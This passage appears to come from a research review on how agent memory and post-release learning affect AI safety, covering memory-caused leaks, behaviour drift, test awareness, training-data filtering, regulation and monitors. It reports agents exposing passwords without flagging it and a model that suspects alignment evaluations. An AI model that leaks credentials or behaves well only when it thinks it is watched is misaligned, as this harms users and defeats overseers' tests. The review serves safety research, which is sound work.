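In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what happens when an agent accumulates ordinary, harmless records. They ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the years before the energy company Enron collapsed. Mistakes piled up with or without memory because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive, so counting mistakes over time would not isolate the effect of the accumulated records.

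The researchers saved copies of the memory at different stages and tested the agent on the same requests with each copy. They blamed memory for an unsafe answer only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content matched something in the records. In one typical failure, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's file.

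The researchers tested eight memory systems in two simulated offices, each with about 4,000 interactions. Systems that searched widely through old records reached failure rates of roughly 30 to 50%, while one that favoured recent records stayed mostly between 10 and 20%. These rates are higher than everyday use would produce, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused at least one system to fail in a pilot. With randomly chosen requests, failure rates were lower but still rose as records accumulated. They also rose when the researchers shuffled the records, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

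A second experiment used OpenClaw and a similar platform, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each of 20 tasks involved a note that the agent had written to itself about an ordinary job, and following the note carelessly would expose passwords. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer notes. Without the extra notes, none of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed a password, so a test with only the original note would have missed the problem. With all 20,000 tokens, each combination exposed passwords in two to seven of the 20 tasks (10 to 35%), and no agent pointed out the problem. These counts are small, but failures increased in all seven combinations.

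Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence as the surrounding text grows, and that routine talk about configuration files makes sensitive material seem ordinary. They measured leaks and other office mistakes, which are far from catastrophic. But an agent that becomes careless with passwords would also make an intruder's work easier.

Memory can also improve safety. *ClawdGo* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that practised recognising security threats, concentrating on its weakest topic in each session. Its average score rose from 80.9 to 96.9 over 16 sessions and stayed there for five more. When the researchers reset its profile before each of those five sessions, it reached only 83.3. In a comparison run that was supposed to pick topics at random, the agent practised the same topic nine times in a row, although it had already mastered it, and finished at 90.4.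 The demonstration was small and used one agent, and a high awareness score doesn't guarantee that an agent will act carefully at work. Together, the two studies suggest that what a memory contains and how the agent searches it matter more than whether the agent has a memory.

### Testing how behaviour develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study how a system changes as it learns, as well as how it behaves at the start. An evaluator would run many copies of it through long series of sessions in a closed test environment. Some sessions would follow a script, some would use simulated people who react to the agent, and some would let the agent choose what to do next. At intervals, the evaluator would pause the learning and run ordinary tests of ability and behaviour. From the results, the evaluator would learn which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often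 each appears.

The same results could train a tool that estimates whether a system is heading towards dangerous behaviour, based on its current state and likely next tasks, so that the developer could step in early. *Continual Learning Bench* already tracks whether ability improves over a series of tasks, and adding safety tests at intervals would be a modest first step.

Forecasting will fail if small differences between agents grow quickly, as they do in weather. Suppose that a difference between two agents doubles every ten sessions. After n sessions, a starting difference d has become

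d × 2^(n/10).

A difference of 0.1% then grows to about 100% in 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 33 sessions. Nobody knows whether AI agents behave like this, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want researchers to test this on current systems.

They also worry that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour. Every test run might end in a harmless pattern even though a rare series of events would lead to a dangerous one. Good runs cannot rule out a dangerous pattern, however many there are, though a single bad run would prove that one exists. Ordinary safety tests of a fixed model have the same limitation, but the evaluator has only one model to search.

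### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well in the test but not in real work, whether or not it has memory across sessions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

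An agent that remembers past tests may recognise the next one more easily. An evaluator could clear the agent's memory first, but would then be testing a different agent from the one people use.

### Removing hazardous material from training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can run them without the developer's input and output filters. The method assumes the model won't learn the missing material later.

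O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted attempts to teach them the removed material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after training. But the models could still use the information when it was in the context window, for example when a search tool supplied it.

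Filtering therefore keeps material out of a model's weights much better than it keeps it out of a session. By the removal test, a model doesn't need cross-session memory to use the filtered material, because a person or a search tool can provide it each time. Written memory would make the material available in later sessions without another search, but it wouldn't necessarily give the model the understanding that comes from thorough training. So filtering could still reduce how well the model uses the material.

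Learning in the weights threatens the measure more directly. Few individual users would produce 300 million tokens of relevant text, but Cursor already collects billions of tokens from general use to update Composer. A shared model that learned this way could take in a lot of hazardous material over time, even if such material were a tiny share of the total. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is only a rough guide to this case, because it used concentrated material and small models.

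A developer could also filter what the model learns from after release. Filtering would work best on text that resembles the material removed from the original training data, and would be harder when dangerous knowledge comes from legitimate work. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of a model that slowly gains dangerous abilities while working in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory. A filter strict enough to prevent this might also stop the model from learning its job.

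Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied filtering to hacking in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

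The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept the new model below a rival open model, which fits Moonshot's aim of not extending what freely available models can do. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. The cuts probably didn't remove more because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better for specialised biological facts, which a model is less likely to work out from the rest of its training.

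Memory played no part in Moonshot's result, but it could narrow the remaining gap. An agent could look up missing techniques and keep notes on them, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't recall it.

### Laws and company frameworks

Several laws single out models for scrutiny based on the computing power used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Wilf-Townsend argues that training computation will become a less reliable guide to ability if models keep improving as people use them. A model could eventually have at least as many versions as users, and an audit before release would cover none of the later versions.

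Learning after release also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps against racial discrimination, another company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate. The agent may have had no way to notice the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Laws that regulate companies instead of models have a similar difficulty, because they focus on what a developer does before release.

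The AI Act allows for learning after release in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider can describe planned changes at the first assessment, and the system can later change within those limits without another assessment. This could work well for a narrow system with predictable updates, but it helps less with a general-purpose agent, because the provider can't list in advance everything the agent might learn.

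*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice requires companies to keep monitoring the most capable general-purpose models after release. The code also calls for companies to update their safety reports when a model's abilities change materially, for instance through further training or new tools, and at least every six months for their most capable models. A major new memory feature might count as a material change. Months of notes in one customer's agent probably would not, because the model itself has not changed. A developer that updated its model as often as Cursor does would make hundreds of updates between reports.

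Company frameworks leave similar room for interpretation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers significant changes to an existing model's deployment, including important new features, if they mean its earlier safety reports no longer apply. This could include a new memory system, but someone at the company has to decide that the change is significant, and gradual learning may never produce an obvious moment to decide. None of Anthropic's thresholds mentions memory, although its risk reports discuss how aims could spread between instances through text.

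Goemans and colleagues think that tests before release will remain important but need other kinds of oversight alongside them. They also think monitoring after release could reduce the risks of models that keep learning, though much depends on how the learning works. The Oxford analysis suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version its developer tested, and retesting it automatically if it passes that limit. It also suggests logging what the model has learned and having regulators certify it continuously. None of these proposals is fully developed, and Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each user's version could seriously invade people's privacy.

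### How memory could help overseers

Unlike an agent that forgets everything, an agent with a readable notes file gives overseers a short record of what it thought worth keeping and what will influence its next session. Overseers or an automatic monitor can check the file before the agent acts on it.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a monitor that examines a request and the records the agent has retrieved for it, before the agent answers. It caught 97% of memory-caused violations in the medical office and 98% in the university office. Judging by its overall scores, roughly half of its alarms were false, so it would be better suited to triggering a minor response, such as having the agent answer without the memory, than to urgently calling a person.

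A reviewer can read all of an agent's notes and still miss their effect. In the password experiment, the extra notes were harmless individually, so a reviewer who read them one by one would have had no reason to delete any. They were dangerous together because they affected how carefully the agent treated another note. Readable memory therefore helps most against an explicit bad instruction or aim, and less against a gradual change in habits.

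Memory could also let developers correct faults sooner. A fixed model repeats a mistake until someone changes its instructions or releases a new version, while a correction in shared memory can reach every agent at its next session. But the correction only works if the agent gives it more weight than it gives older records. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an agent used an outdated postcode from its memory even though the current email thread contained the right one.

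Changes in the weights are harder to inspect, but developers can limit or reverse them. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest pausing the learning, or restoring an earlier version, when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. They also suggest update rules that shrink the differences between agents. If each update reduced the difference between two agents by 10%, only about 12% of it would remain after 20 updates (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so forecasts would become easier with time. But the effects of an agent's useful experiences might fade in the same way.

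Developers could also look inside the model after each update to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. This could be quicker than testing thousands of requests, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. However, current methods for studying a model's internals mostly describe fixed models, and researchers have no mature way to follow a mechanism through many updates.

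Developers have commercial reasons to keep memory readable, since text files help them find faults and let customers correct an agent. As companies build more tools around these files, switching to memory in the weights will become more expensive. A small gain in ability might not justify the expense, but a large one probably would, particularly in research, where learning in the weights might achieve the most.
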